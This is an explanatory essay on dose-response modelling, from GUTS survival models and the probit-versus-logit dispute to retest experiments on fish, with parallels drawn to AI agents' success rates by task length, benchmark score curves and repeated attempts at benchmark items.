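Ecotoxicologists, who study the effects of pollutants on wildlife, often record when each animal dies as well as whether it dies. By 2011 they had many models for such data, some based on individual tolerance and others on chance, but these assumptions were often unstated. *General Unified Threshold Model of Survival* (Jager, Albert and colleagues, 2011) aimed to make these assumptions explicit in one framework, known as GUTS. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Opinion on the state of the art* (2018) describes it as a mathematical unification of almost all the earlier models.

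In the full version, as *The application and limitations of exposure multiplication factors in sublethal effect modelling* sets it out, the animal takes up the chemical and eliminates it, and the chemical inside the body causes damage, which the animal gradually repairs. Each animal has a threshold of damage z, drawn from a probability distribution. Below the threshold the chemical does not kill. Above it, the animal faces a hazard, meaning a risk of death per unit of time, of

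hazard = b × (D − z)

where D is the current damage and b is called the killing rate. Two changes to this model give the two explanations:

- **Individual tolerance:** if b is made infinitely large, an animal dies the moment its damage passes its threshold. Only the spread of thresholds then produces the curve.
- **Stochastic death:** if every animal has the same threshold, the hazard is the same for all animals with the same damage, and only chance decides which of them die first.

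The one-hit model is a special case of stochastic death. If the shared threshold is zero and damage stays constant at D for time t, the share killed is 1 − exp(−btD), which has the one-hit form with damage in place of dose.

GUTS models deaths over time, so it can distinguish between explanations that fit the final death counts equally well. Suppose the damage to the fish in a tank quickly reaches a constant level, and half the fish die the next day. Under stochastic death, half the remaining fish should die each day after that. Under individual tolerance, the deaths should stop, because the surviving fish have thresholds above their level of damage.

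Real data seldom clearly favour one view over the other. Researchers usually fit both variants and compare them, and *Comparison of visual assessment and quantitative goodness-of-fit metrics on GUTS model fits* does this for 14 datasets. In *Deltamethrin-Induced Respiratory and Behavioral Effects and Adverse Outcome Pathways (AOP)*, a study of tilapia exposed to an insecticide, stochastic death fitted better, scoring 249 on the Akaike information criterion against 271 for the other variant (lower is better). Yet at the highest concentration both variants predicted more survivors than there were. A better score for one variant is also weak evidence that it is true, since a mixture of the two might fit better than either. *A Method to Predict and Understand Fish Survival Under Dynamic Chemical Stress* treats the variants as extremes, with the real behaviour probably somewhere between them,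 and notes that the mixed model is harder to calibrate.

### Tasks of growing length

The closest AI counterpart to these models concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. Task length is again the dose, and failure takes the place of death. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failing in each minute of human working time. If T is the length at which it succeeds half the time, METR's 50% time horizon, then its chance of success on a task of length t is

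success = exp(−λt) = 2^(−t/T), with λ = ln 2/T

In Ord's model, an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as the chance of survival falls with dose in the one-hit model. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take humans 59 minutes, so its risk of failure would be about 1.2% per human minute. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks, that the agent has to complete them all, and that it seldom recovers from a mistake. He drew exponential curves over METR's data for six agents and judged that they fitted roughly as well as METR's logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two. Both kinds of curve look like a falling S when task length is on a log axis.

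Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, started from a different feature of long tasks, which is that they are more likely to contain one very hard subtask. His model reduces each attempt to a contest between two sets of random numbers. The task draws n_T numbers and the AI model draws n_M from the same distribution, and the model succeeds if the largest number overall is one of its own. Any of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so

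success = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to the length of the task, the chance of success becomes T/(T + t), or 1/(1 + t/T). Its logit is ln T − ln t, a straight line in log length with a slope of −1. The chance of failure, t/(t + T), is the mass-action formula with n = 1 and length in place of concentration.

Hilton's formula also gives a rising S-curve for a benchmark whose items are all equally hard. With n_T fixed, a model scores 50% when its number of draws, n_M, equals n_T, 67% when n_M is twice n_T, and 91% when n_M is ten times n_T. He took the idea from a paper on the board game Hex, in which an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of its games.

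The two models of task success nearly agree on short tasks and part company on long ones.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% length | Constant hazard | Largest draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |

If an agent attempted a hundred tasks, each ten times as long as those it completes half the time, it would probably fail all of them under Ord's model and complete about nine under Hilton's.

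Although both models are stated in terms of chance, neither curve requires randomness during an attempt. Suppose that an agent cannot do a small share of one-minute subtasks, and that these are scattered at random through the tasks. The share of tasks without any of them would fall exponentially with length, as in Ord's model, but the agent would fail the same tasks on every attempt. In Hilton's model, the task's numbers could likewise be drawn once, when somebody writes the task, and stay fixed. Some tasks of a given length would then be permanently harder than others, but the average success rate at that length would not change.

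### What the success data show

Ord first compared the models by the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. Under a constant hazard, this length is 0.32 times the 50% length. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, give a ratio of about 0.25. Hilton's formula gives exactly 0.25, but the match is not independent support for the formula, because METR reads both lengths off a fitted logistic curve, and any such curve with a slope of −1 has that ratio.

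The slopes themselves are a better test, because Hilton's model predicts the same value for every agent. He ran METR's code for 14 AI models and found slopes from −0.71 to −1.13, averaging about −0.86. Most are slightly shallower than predicted. Hilton attributed this to noise in the measured task lengths, which flattens a curve. Part of the difference may have come from the fitting, since METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a penalty term in its code had made all the curves slightly too shallow.

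Humans depart further from both models. Their fitted slope in Hilton's table is −0.56. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where Hilton's formula predicts 11%. Ord wrote that a constant hazard would give 6.25% at 12 hours, but his formula gives that figure at six hours and 0.4% at 12, so the discrepancy is larger than he thought.

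Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which is a standard generalisation of the constant hazard:

success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, and if κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), which gave 0.6 as the typical value for AI agents. At ten times the 50% length, a κ of 0.6 implies a success rate of about 6%, far closer to Hilton's 9% than to the 0.1% implied by a constant hazard. Hamilton found that the Weibull and the logistic each fitted better for seven AI models.

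A falling curve of this kind does not show that agents get safer as they work, because differences between tasks can produce it too. Ord had raised the possibility in a footnote in 2025. Among tasks with different but constant hazards, the dangerous ones are less likely to survive to any great length, so the average hazard falls even though no single task's hazard does. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any logistic curve in log length with a slope between 0 and −1 could be a mixture of constant hazards. For a slope of −1 the proof takes one line. If the hazard λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/T, the average success rate is

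∫ T e^(−Tλ) × e^(−λt) dλ = T/(T + t)

Ord's model therefore also predicts Hilton's curve when some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Zhao also shows that hazards that rise during each task could give the same curve if the tasks differed enough.

Tasks of equal length appear to differ in difficulty. METR ran its agents several times on many tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, counted how often all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result. If runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the agent and the task's length, this should have happened about 60% of the time, but it happened 83% of the time. They also found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, whereas under both Ord's and Hilton's models a task 15 times as long should be much harder.

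## The view that the curve is a convenient description, and the dispute over probits and logits

Thresholds and chance can produce the same S-curve, so someone who only wants to know how many insects a spray will kill doesn't have to choose between them. Statisticians came to this view slowly, largely through a narrower dispute over whether to fit the normal curve or the logistic. Finney, who had long defended the probit, accepted by about 1970 that what matters is how the probability of response depends on dose. Cramer quotes him as calling the tolerance distribution "merely a substructure leading to this".

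### Berkson's case for the logit

In *Application of the logistic function to bio-assay* (1944), Berkson offered the logistic curve as easier to fit and no less accurate. Probit analysis needs a provisional line, working probits and repeated fitting. In the method Berkson came to defend, the statistician takes the logit of each observed percentage, weights each batch by n × p × (1 − p), where n is the batch size and p is the observed share of deaths, and fits a straight line once.

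On Finney's aphid data, this single pass gives an ED50 of 4.85 mg per litre, the same as the maximum likelihood probit fit to two decimal places. When every animal in a batch dies, or none does, the logit is infinite and the statistician has to substitute a finite value.

Berkson also compared the two curves on seven published data sets. The logistic fitted somewhat better by the chi-square test, which measures the gap between observed and expected counts.

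He had a theoretical argument too. Chemists and students of population already used the logistic curve for growth that feeds on itself but runs out of room. If P is the share of the maximum already reached at time t, the rate of growth is

dP/dt = β × P × (1 − P)

and the solution is a straight line in logits: logit of P = α + βt. In an autocatalytic reaction, for instance, the product speeds up its own formation while the raw material runs down. Berkson had written about such reactions in 1929 with Lowell Reed, who had used the same curve for the population of the United States. Since the logistic described so many physical and chemical processes, Berkson thought it might have a better theoretical basis than the normal curve.

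The population work shows the risk of relying on such parallels. According to Cramer, the curve that Reed and Raymond Pearl published in 1920 fitted the American census well from 1790 to 1910, but it implied an upper limit of 197 million people, which the country has long since passed. *Why logistic (sigmoid) ogive and not autocatalytic curve?* recounts that Pearl preferred the name "logistic" to "autocatalytic" because the second name tied the curve to one physical process.

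In *Why I prefer logits to probits* (1951), Berkson tried to adapt the autocatalytic argument to bioassay. Cramer thinks the argument failed to convince because it concerns a process over time. In a bioassay, different batches get different doses, and the deaths at 10 mg are not a later stage of the deaths at 5 mg. The mass-action derivation avoids this problem because it relates the response directly to concentration.

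Berkson also questioned whether fixed individual tolerances existed, partly because of results from people who took the same test more than once. If he was right, defenders of the probit lost their main reason for preferring the normal curve. But his doubts about tolerances would not have been a reason to prefer the logistic, which can describe a distribution of tolerances equally well.

### How close the curves are

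The normal and logistic curves nearly coincide when the logistic is scaled so that its logit rises by 1.7 for each standard deviation. The table compares the two curves at this scale.

| Standard deviations above the median | Normal curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

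Feiveson (2010), in *probit vs. logit*, found that a scaling factor of 1.701 best matches the logistic curve to the normal curve. The largest gap is then about two standard deviations from the median, where the normal curve gives 97.9% and the logistic 97.0%. The differences below the median are the same size but in the opposite direction. The best factor depends a little on which part of the curve matters. For tests where people are expected to answer more than 70% of the items correctly, Linacre, in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive*, recommends a value equivalent to about 1.63. Cramer calls the resemblance "a sheer algebraic coincidence", as neither formula derives from the other.

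An experimenter who knew both curves in advance and tested only at the dose where they differ most would need about 2,500 animals for an 80% chance of telling 97.9% from 97.0% at the 5% significance level. Real experimenters don't know the curves in advance and have to fit both to the same data, which brings the curves closer together over the doses tested. Chambers and Cox (1967), in *Discrimination between alternative binary response models*, concluded that one can tell the models apart only with large samples and some observations at extreme doses.

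A simulation in *Binomial Link Functions*, a set of lecture slides by Murray and Munz, gives a sense of what "large" means. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets from a normal curve, each with 1,000 all-or-none observations. They fitted normal and logistic curves to each dataset and compared the deviance, a standard measure of misfit. The logistic curve fitted better in about 30% of the datasets, even though all the data came from a normal curve.

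Berkson's seven comparisons are therefore weak evidence that the logistic is the truer curve, but they do support his more modest claim that a biologist loses no accuracy by using it. Bliss had conceded much of this in 1935, when he wrote that the two curves were "experimentally inseparable between kills of 15 and 85 per cent".

### The replies of the defenders

The established school regarded the logit as slightly disreputable. In a 1957 book on the lognormal distribution, quoted by Cramer, Aitchison and Brown dismiss the logit in one sentence because it "lacks a well-recognized and manageable frequency distribution of tolerances".

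The important words in that sentence are "well-recognized and manageable", because the logistic curve does have a tolerance distribution. If the logit is a + bx at log dose x, the corresponding density of tolerances is

f(x) = b × e^(a + bx) / (1 + e^(a + bx))²

The logistic tolerance distribution is a symmetrical bell, slightly more peaked than the normal and with heavier tails. Bliss remarked that his approach and the logistic one differed mathematically only in the distribution of susceptibility they assumed. This view is now standard in software manuals. SAS's *Tolerance Distribution* derives the response curve from a population of tolerances with whichever distribution the user selects, and notes that the logistic's scale parameter is not its standard deviation.

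So the defenders of probits could not object that logits are incompatible with tolerances. They could still argue that there are biological reasons to expect a normal distribution, such as Bliss's argument from averages over cells, and none to expect a logistic one. But this was hard to test, because an experiment with a few hundred insects cannot distinguish the two distributions.

Finney gave rival curves only about two pages in his second edition, under the heading "Alternative tolerance distributions". He thus treated the curves as distributions of tolerances, an interpretation that Berkson disputed. In the preface Finney admitted that he had not discussed alternative methods as fully as he would have liked, but he singled out the angle transformation rather than the logit. Under that method, the response is sin²θ, where θ rises linearly with dose from 0° to 90°. The curve therefore reaches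 0% and 100% at finite doses, unlike the normal and logistic curves.

The dispute over probits and logits became harder to settle because Berkson also attacked maximum likelihood. He wanted to replace it with minimum chi-square, which chooses the curve that minimizes the chi-square measure of misfit. In *Maximum Likelihood and Minimum X2 Estimates of the Logistic Function* (1955), he compared the two methods on small samples and found that minimum chi-square estimates varied less from sample to sample but usually had a somewhat larger bias, which he considered small enough to ignore. Fisher and Berkson argued about such matters in print, in exchanges that Cramer describes as acrimonious. The choice of method is separate from the choice of curve, since one can fit a logistic by maximum likelihood, as nearly everyone now does. Berkson lost the argument over method, and he probably made his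 case for the logit less welcome by pressing both arguments at once.

### Why the logit prevailed

The logit's convenience helped it spread in laboratories before statisticians accepted it. Until the 1960s most people fitted curves with pencil and paper, printed tables and special graph paper. Berkson designed logistic graph paper, and the standard tables by Fisher and Yates covered probits from 1938 and logits from 1957. Computers later removed most of the difference in labour, but by then statisticians had found other advantages in the logit.

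One of these concerns sampling. Suppose that the odds of a disease are 1 to 50 among people exposed to some chemical and 1 to 100 among everyone else, so exposure doubles the odds. Because the disease is rare, an epidemiologist saves effort by studying every patient but only a tenth of the healthy people. The odds in the sample become 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. Both logits have risen by ln 10, and exposure still doubles the odds. But the difference in probits between the two groups has grown from 0.27 to 0.37, though the disease has not changed. Paul Allison, in a post for Statistical Horizons, notes that no link function other than the logit allows this kind of sampling without biasing the estimated effects. Epidemiologists rely on such sampling in case-control studies, which start from patients and look for comparable healthy people.

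The logit also simplifies the likelihood. If r of the n animals in a batch die at log dose x, the logarithm of the likelihood, apart from a constant, is the sum over batches of

r × (a + bx) − n × ln(1 + e^(a + bx))

The deaths enter the logistic log-likelihood only through the intercept a times the total number of deaths, plus the slope b times the sum of the log doses at which they occurred. Bliss's beetle experiment had 291 deaths, at an average log concentration of 1.829. Once the batch sizes and concentrations are known, the logistic fit depends on the deaths only through those two numbers, a simplification the probit lacks. This lets statisticians derive exact tests for small samples and remove unwanted differences between groups by calculating probabilities given each group's total.

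David Cox and others developed these properties from the late 1950s, and the logit came into wider use with logistic regression, which relates an all-or-none outcome to several causes at once. Logistic regression does not require a theory of tolerances, and most of its users had none.

In 1973 the economist Daniel McFadden, who was working on a public transport project in California, gave the logit a theoretical basis in the psychology of choice. In his model, a traveller attaches a partly random value to each means of transport and takes the one with the highest value. If the random parts follow a particular skewed distribution, the probabilities of choosing each option have the logistic form. Cramer considers this a deeper foundation than any that supporters of the probit had offered in bioassay. It is a reason to use the logit for commuters, but not for beetles exposed to poison gas, because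 the beetles make no choice.

Allison cautions that mathematical convenience does not make the logit more realistic. The probit also has some advantages. For example, when several all-or-none outcomes depend on correlated hidden quantities, statisticians can use the multivariate normal distribution, which has no comparable logistic version. The history thus gives little support to either side's view of why animals die.

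### Three curves for one set of beetles

The data for which Bliss needed two lines have become a standard exercise in comparing links. They cover 481 flour beetles in eight batches. Murray and Munz fit them with the probit, the logit and a third link, the complementary log-log:

ln(−ln(1 − P)) = a + bx

Its curve is asymmetric, rising slowly from 0% and approaching 100% quickly, whereas the other two have the same shape at both ends. The table shows how many deaths each fitted curve predicts.

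| Gas (mg per litre) | Beetles | Killed | Probit | Logit | Complementary log-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.1 | 59 | 6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 53.0 | 60 | 13 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| 56.9 | 62 | 18 | 23.5 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| 60.8 | 56 | 28 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 30.4 |
| 64.8 | 63 | 52 | 49.6 | 50.1 | 47.8 |
| 68.7 | 59 | 53 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| 72.6 | 62 | 61 | 59.7 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| 76.5 | 60 | 60 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 59.9 |

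Murray and Munz give deviances of 10.12 for the probit, 11.23 for the logit and 3.45 for the complementary log-log, and the counts in the table reproduce these figures. Each fit has six degrees of freedom, from eight batches minus two estimated constants. If a model is correct, its deviance should be about 6 on average. Chance alone would produce a deviance at least as large as the probit's about 12% of the time, the logit's 8% of the time, and the complementary log-log's 75% of the time. A test at the 5% level would reject none of the three models.

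The observed deaths are about 28 times as probable under the best complementary log-log curve as under the best probit curve, and both curves have the same number of constants. This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that mortality in this experiment was asymmetric on the log scale. A statistician who picks the best of several curves after seeing the data should discount it somewhat. In Murray and Munz's simulation, the complementary log-log curve fitted better than the true curve in about 9% of the datasets.

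Asymmetry does not establish how the beetles died, because someone who believes in thresholds can conclude that log tolerances are skewed, with a long tail of unusually delicate beetles and few unusually hardy ones. This skew could arise if a beetle dies when the weakest of its many vital parts fails. Its tolerance would then be the smallest of many values, which often follows roughly this distribution.

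Someone who believes in chance can write the same fitted curve as

P = 1 − exp(−(d/62.4)^9.6)

where d is the concentration in milligrams per litre, and suppose that all the beetles are identical. The formula resembles the one-hit model, which has an exponent of 1 and was not steep enough for these beetles. Fisher first used this link in 1922 for a pure one-hit problem, estimating the number of microbes in soil or water from the share of diluted samples that contained at least one.

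A third possibility is that the curve is symmetrical and the dose scale is wrong. In several series of fumigation tests with a similar bend at the low doses, Bliss used Langmuir's adsorption formula to convert the concentration of gas into the amount that the insects' tissues might take up. A single probit line then fitted each series adequately, which he said was to be expected because the conversion added two constants. A bend in the line may therefore come from the tolerances, from the risk of death at each concentration or from how the experimenter measured the dose, and eight death counts are too few to show which.

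For many practical purposes, this uncertainty hardly matters. The three fits put the median lethal concentration at 59.0, 59.1 and 60.1 mg per litre. If the curves are read as tolerance distributions, their standard deviations are 0.051, 0.053 and 0.058 log units, or between 12% and 14% in concentration. Bliss's own figure was lower, at 0.039, because he left out the two weakest doses. That omission affected the estimated spread more than the choice among the three curves does.

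### Benchmark curves as descriptions

Ho and colleagues had similarly practical reasons for choosing the logistic curve for benchmark scores. They wanted the simplest model that could put many benchmarks on one scale, and a smooth S-curve matched the general pattern of scores. They interpret the curve's slope as the spread of task difficulty, but the fitting does not depend on that interpretation.

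They also tested how much the shape matters by replacing the S-curve with a clipped straight line:

score = α × (C − D), but never below 0% or above 100%

Here D is the capability at which the score first rises above zero, whereas in the logistic version it is the capability at which the score reaches 50%. On the threshold reading, task difficulties are spread evenly from D to D + 1/α. Few people who write benchmarks would expect such an even distribution with sharp limits at both ends.

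Ho and colleagues concluded that the clipped line and the logistic S-curve perform similarly well. They used ten-fold cross-validation, repeatedly fitting each model to nine-tenths of the scores and predicting the rest. The clipped line had an R² of 0.868 and the logistic 0.864. The mean squared errors were 0.0095 and 0.0098, so a typical prediction was off by nearly ten percentage points with either model. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria each favoured the logistic by 18 points. Both models have 253 parameters, so that difference reflects closeness of fit and not a penalty for complexity.

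A straight line clipped at 0 and 100 percent, with a well-chosen slope, stays within six percentage points of a logistic curve everywhere, and the cumulative normal curve stays within one. Benchmark scores that scatter by ten points around either prediction are therefore weak evidence of whether task difficulties follow a normal, logistic or uniform distribution. Part of the scatter comes from assuming that one number can describe a model's capability, and changing the curve would not remove it.

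A straight line has some merit as a description. Battey, Cox and Jackson, in *On the Linear in Probability Model for Binary Data*, point out that a model that is linear in the probabilities sometimes has a more direct interpretation than a logistic one. On a benchmark, its slope is the number of percentage points gained per unit of capability. With a logistic curve, the same improvement in capability adds more points near 50% than near 90%.

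The choice of curve usually matters little when a researcher is estimating the capability at which models solve half the items, filling in a missing score between known ones, or comparing models whose scores lie well inside the benchmark's range. It matters more for forecasts of when models will solve the last few per cent of the items, because the clipped line reaches 100% there while the logistic is still approaching it.

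Even the estimated spread of difficulty depends only modestly on the choice of curve. When the clipped line is fitted as closely as possible to a logistic, the standard deviation of its thresholds is about 10% smaller than the logistic's. Treating the slope as a measure of difficulty at all is a much bigger assumption than the choice of curve, as the gradual item curves in Lawley's intelligence test showed.

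## What happens when the same individual is tested again

A dose-response curve usually contains one result per animal. If an experimenter exposes 100 beetles to a gas and 50 die, those 50 may have been more delicate than the rest or just unlucky. A second test on the same individuals can distinguish these explanations, because only delicacy carries over from one test to the next.

### Why one curve is not enough

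Suppose each individual has a usual threshold, and these usual thresholds are normally distributed on the log dose scale with mean m and standard deviation s. On each occasion, the individual's actual threshold differs from its usual one by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation t. An individual with usual threshold u then responds to log dose x with probability Φ((x − u)/t). If t is zero, this is the threshold explanation. If s is zero, all individuals have the same usual threshold, and their responses to the same dose differ only by chance.

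The threshold on the day of the test is the sum of two independent normal quantities, so its variance is s² + t². The curve for the whole population is therefore

P = Φ((x − m) / √(s² + t²))

Lawley's formula for test scores has the same form. Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, a population with s = 0.6 and t = 0.8 has the same curve as one with s = 1 and t = 0, or one with s = 0 and t = 1. Testing more animals or more doses would measure the curve more precisely but would not show which population produced it.

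A second test shows the difference. At the midpoint, half of each population responds the first time. If thresholds are fixed, the same half responds again, so 50% respond twice. If only chance is at work, 25% do. In between, the two results are correlated because each individual brings the same usual threshold to both tests. The correlation between its actual thresholds on the two occasions, often called the repeatability, is

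r = s² / (s² + t²)

For two normal quantities with correlation r, the share of individuals that respond both times at the midpoint is

1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π

With s = 0.6 and t = 0.8, r is 0.36 and the share is about 31%. The table also shows the results over five tests.

| s | t | r | Respond in one test | Respond in both of two | Respond at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
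| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 50% | 31% | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 97% |

An experimenter can also work backwards from the retest results to r. If 40% of individuals respond both times, r is about 0.81. The curve gives s² + t², so combining it with r gives s and t separately.

The mixed population in the third row is easy to mistake for one governed by pure chance. Fixed differences make up more than a third of its variance, yet its 31% is much closer to the 25% expected from pure chance than to the 50% expected from fixed differences alone. An experimenter would need to test about 450 individuals twice each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 31% from 25% at the 5% significance level.

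The calculation also assumes that the first test leaves the individual unchanged and that the random amounts in the two tests are independent. An illness that lasts a week would count as a fixed difference if the tests were a day apart and as chance if they were a month apart.

### Retests of people and fish

In 1951, Berkson argued against fixed tolerances using results from people who took the same test more than once. Zhao and Newman (2007), in *The Theory Underlying Dose–Response Models Influences Predictions for Intermittent Exposures*, describe this as a simple experiment whose result did not support individual tolerances. Berkson interpreted the result to mean that the same individual may respond differently from time to time. Such a result is evidence against t = 0, but it does not show how large s is.

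Few toxicologists took up the idea. Half a century later, Newman and McCloskey found that technical books still gave individual tolerance as the only explanation of the probit model. They blamed this partly on the field's preoccupation with whether the normal or the logistic curve fitted better.

In their own experiments, they kept the concentration constant and measured each fish's tolerance by how long it took to respond, rather than by the dose needed to affect it. In the first experiment, they exposed 40 zebra fish to about 50 mg per litre of benzocaine, an anaesthetic, and timed how long each took to reach a set stage of anaesthesia. They did this five times, with a week's rest between trials. If each fish has a fixed threshold, the fish should succumb in the same order every time, but if the order is pure chance, the result of one trial should not help predict the next.

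The fish largely kept the same order from trial to trial. Newman and McCloskey analysed the logarithm of the times, adjusting for each fish's weight and for small differences between trials. The variance between fish was 0.220, and the residual variance, which reflects variation in the same fish across trials, was 0.084. Lasting differences between fish therefore made up about 72% of the combined variance. A fish one standard deviation above the average took about 1.6 times as long as the average fish, while a trial one residual standard deviation above a fish's own average took about 1.3 times as long as was typical for that fish. If both components are normal, a fish in the slower half in one trial would be in the slower half in the next about three times out of four.

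The times showed no consistent trend over the five trials, which suggests that the fish neither built up resistance nor accumulated damage. The residual may include errors in timing as well as real changes in the fish, so 28% is probably an upper estimate of the part due to chance within each fish.

A dead fish cannot be tested again, so the experiments on death compared groups instead. Newman and McCloskey put 360 female mosquitofish in water with about 13,000 mg of salt per litre, and another 160 in a weaker solution that killed none of them. They ended the exposure after 144 hours, when 43 fish in the strong solution had died. More died over the following weeks, bringing the total to 202, or 56%. After at least four weeks' rest, the researchers exposed fish from both groups to the strong solution.

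If each fish had a fixed threshold, the first exposure would have killed the least tolerant 56% of one group, and the survivors should have easily outlived the fish from the weak solution. But the survivors lived only about 11% longer, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.21).

The second exposure lasted 387 hours, much longer than the first, so some survivors of the first could have died even if thresholds were fixed. Comparing the two groups accounts for this. Newman and McCloskey's fitted survival curves imply that about 46% of the fish from the weak solution died within the 387 hours. If thresholds were fixed, nearly all of these would have been delicate fish of the kind that the strong solution had already killed in the other group, so that group should have had almost no deaths. Its fitted curve implies that about 39% died.

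Newman and McCloskey repeated the experiment with pentachlorophenol, a pesticide and wood preservative. The first exposure killed 42% of the fish in the stronger solution. If thresholds were fixed, the median survivor should have died in the second exposure when 71% of the comparison fish were dead, because 71% is halfway between 42% and 100%. In one tank, half the comparison fish had died after about 33 hours. With fixed thresholds, the survivors' median would have been about 41 hours, but the fitted median was 35. In the other tank, both groups had a median of 28 hours, although the survivors' median would have been 33 with fixed thresholds. These gaps of five or six hours are modest, but they are in the direction expected if chance within each fish affects when it dies.

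### Whether the survivors were weakened

Fixed thresholds could still explain these results if the first exposure harmed the survivors. The survivors would be hardier than average because the less tolerant individuals had died, but the damage would have weakened them, and the two effects might cancel. Newman and McCloskey accepted that the late deaths in the salt experiment made this more plausible, but replied that the fish had had time to recover and that the comparison fish had also been in fairly strong salt water. They added that explaining the results by chance alone takes one assumption, while explaining them by fixed thresholds and lasting damage takes two.

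The appeal to simplicity is not very persuasive, because fish dying weeks after leaving the salt is evidence of lasting damage. The pentachlorophenol experiment gives a better answer, because the deaths ended within eight hours of the end of the exposure. Newman and McCloskey calculated from studies of how a similar-sized fish clears the poison that only about 0.1% of it would have remained after four weeks. Fish can also become somewhat used to pentachlorophenol, but that would have made the survivors live longer, and they hardly did. A defender of fixed thresholds therefore has to suppose that the effects of selection and damage nearly cancelled out for two poisons that act in different ways.

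Zhao and Newman later ran a similar test on amphipods, which are small freshwater crustaceans, keeping each animal in its own well. They used copper sulphate and pentachlorophenol, did each experiment twice, and included a group with no earlier exposure to either. In the two copper experiments, 51% and 42% of the strongly exposed animals died during the first exposure or the recovery period. The survivors' death rate in the second exposure was statistically indistinguishable from that of the other groups.

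The pentachlorophenol results were more mixed. The survivors died more slowly at first but caught up later. Zhao and Newman therefore looked separately at the first 14 to 16 hours, the time the comparison groups took to lose the same share of animals as the strongly exposed group had already lost. Hardly any survivors should have died in that time if thresholds were fixed, and nearly half should have died, as in the comparison groups, if death were purely a matter of chance. Between 25% and 30% of them died.

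Thresholds may have mattered more than Zhao and Newman concluded. They judged that chance was dominant and that thresholds might have played a minor role, but a death rate of 25% to 30% is about halfway between the two pure predictions. In the normal model above, it corresponds to a repeatability of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. This estimate is uncertain because each experiment had only about 60 survivors, and the difference from the comparison groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.03 and 0.06).

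### Repeated poisonings

These results matter for wildlife exposed to the same poison repeatedly. In Newman and McCloskey's thought experiment, three releases at the LC50 leave 50% of the population alive if thresholds are fixed and 12.5% if only chance decides. With the mixture of s = 0.6 and t = 0.8, 21% survive. Zhao and Newman point out that under fixed thresholds only the most severe release matters, because anything that survives it will also survive the milder ones. If chance decides, every release adds to the deaths.

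Vu and Klaine (2014), in *Testing the individual effective dose hypothesis*, came close to carrying out the thought experiment. They gave water fleas (*Daphnia magna*) four 24-hour doses of copper over 24 days, moving the survivors to clean water between doses. Each dose was the median lethal concentration for the animals' age, because older water fleas are more sensitive. Vu and Klaine had already found that five days was enough for recovery. Chance explained both survival and reproduction well.

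Laboratories often keep *Daphnia magna* as clones, which give S-shaped curves even though the animals have no genetic differences. Newman and McCloskey cite this as a reason to doubt that inborn tolerance explains every probit curve. However, clones can still differ in tolerance because of age, feeding and development, so their S-shaped curves do not rule out thresholds. Retesting the same individuals addresses the question more directly.

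The balance between s and t may also depend on the dose. Newman and McCloskey suggest, from their pilot studies and earlier work on mercury, that lasting differences between fish may be more visible at low concentrations and obscured by chance at high ones. A repeatability measured in one experiment therefore applies only to that species, poison and range of doses. Repeatability was high for zebra fish exposed to benzocaine, but amphipods exposed to copper showed no clear sign of lasting differences.

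### Repeated attempts at a benchmark item

Language models are easier to retest than fish because a trained model does not change when it answers a question. Each attempt starts from the same state unless someone gives the model a record of earlier attempts, so the objection about weakened survivors does not apply.

Pure thresholds predict no gain from repeated attempts. A model that solves 500 of 1,000 items on the first attempt should solve the same 500 every time. If every item instead has an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, the share solved at least once in five attempts is

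1 − (1/2)⁵ = 97%

For the mixed population above, it is 88%. This score counts an item as solved if any attempt is right, so it is higher than the success rate of a user who asks once or cannot tell which of five answers is correct.

The randomness comes from how a model produces text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the software always takes the most probable token instead, repeated attempts should give nearly the same answer. The experimenter can therefore change t with a software setting, which has no counterpart in an experiment on fish.

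Suppose a model chooses directly between two options, and gives the right one a probability of 55% on one item and 45% on another. If its answers are drawn at random with these probabilities, it sometimes solves each item. If the software always picks the more probable option, the model always solves the first item and never the second. This also makes the benchmark curve steeper, because only s then contributes to its width. With s = 0.6 and t = 0.8, a model one unit above the midpoint scores 84% with random draws and 95% without them.

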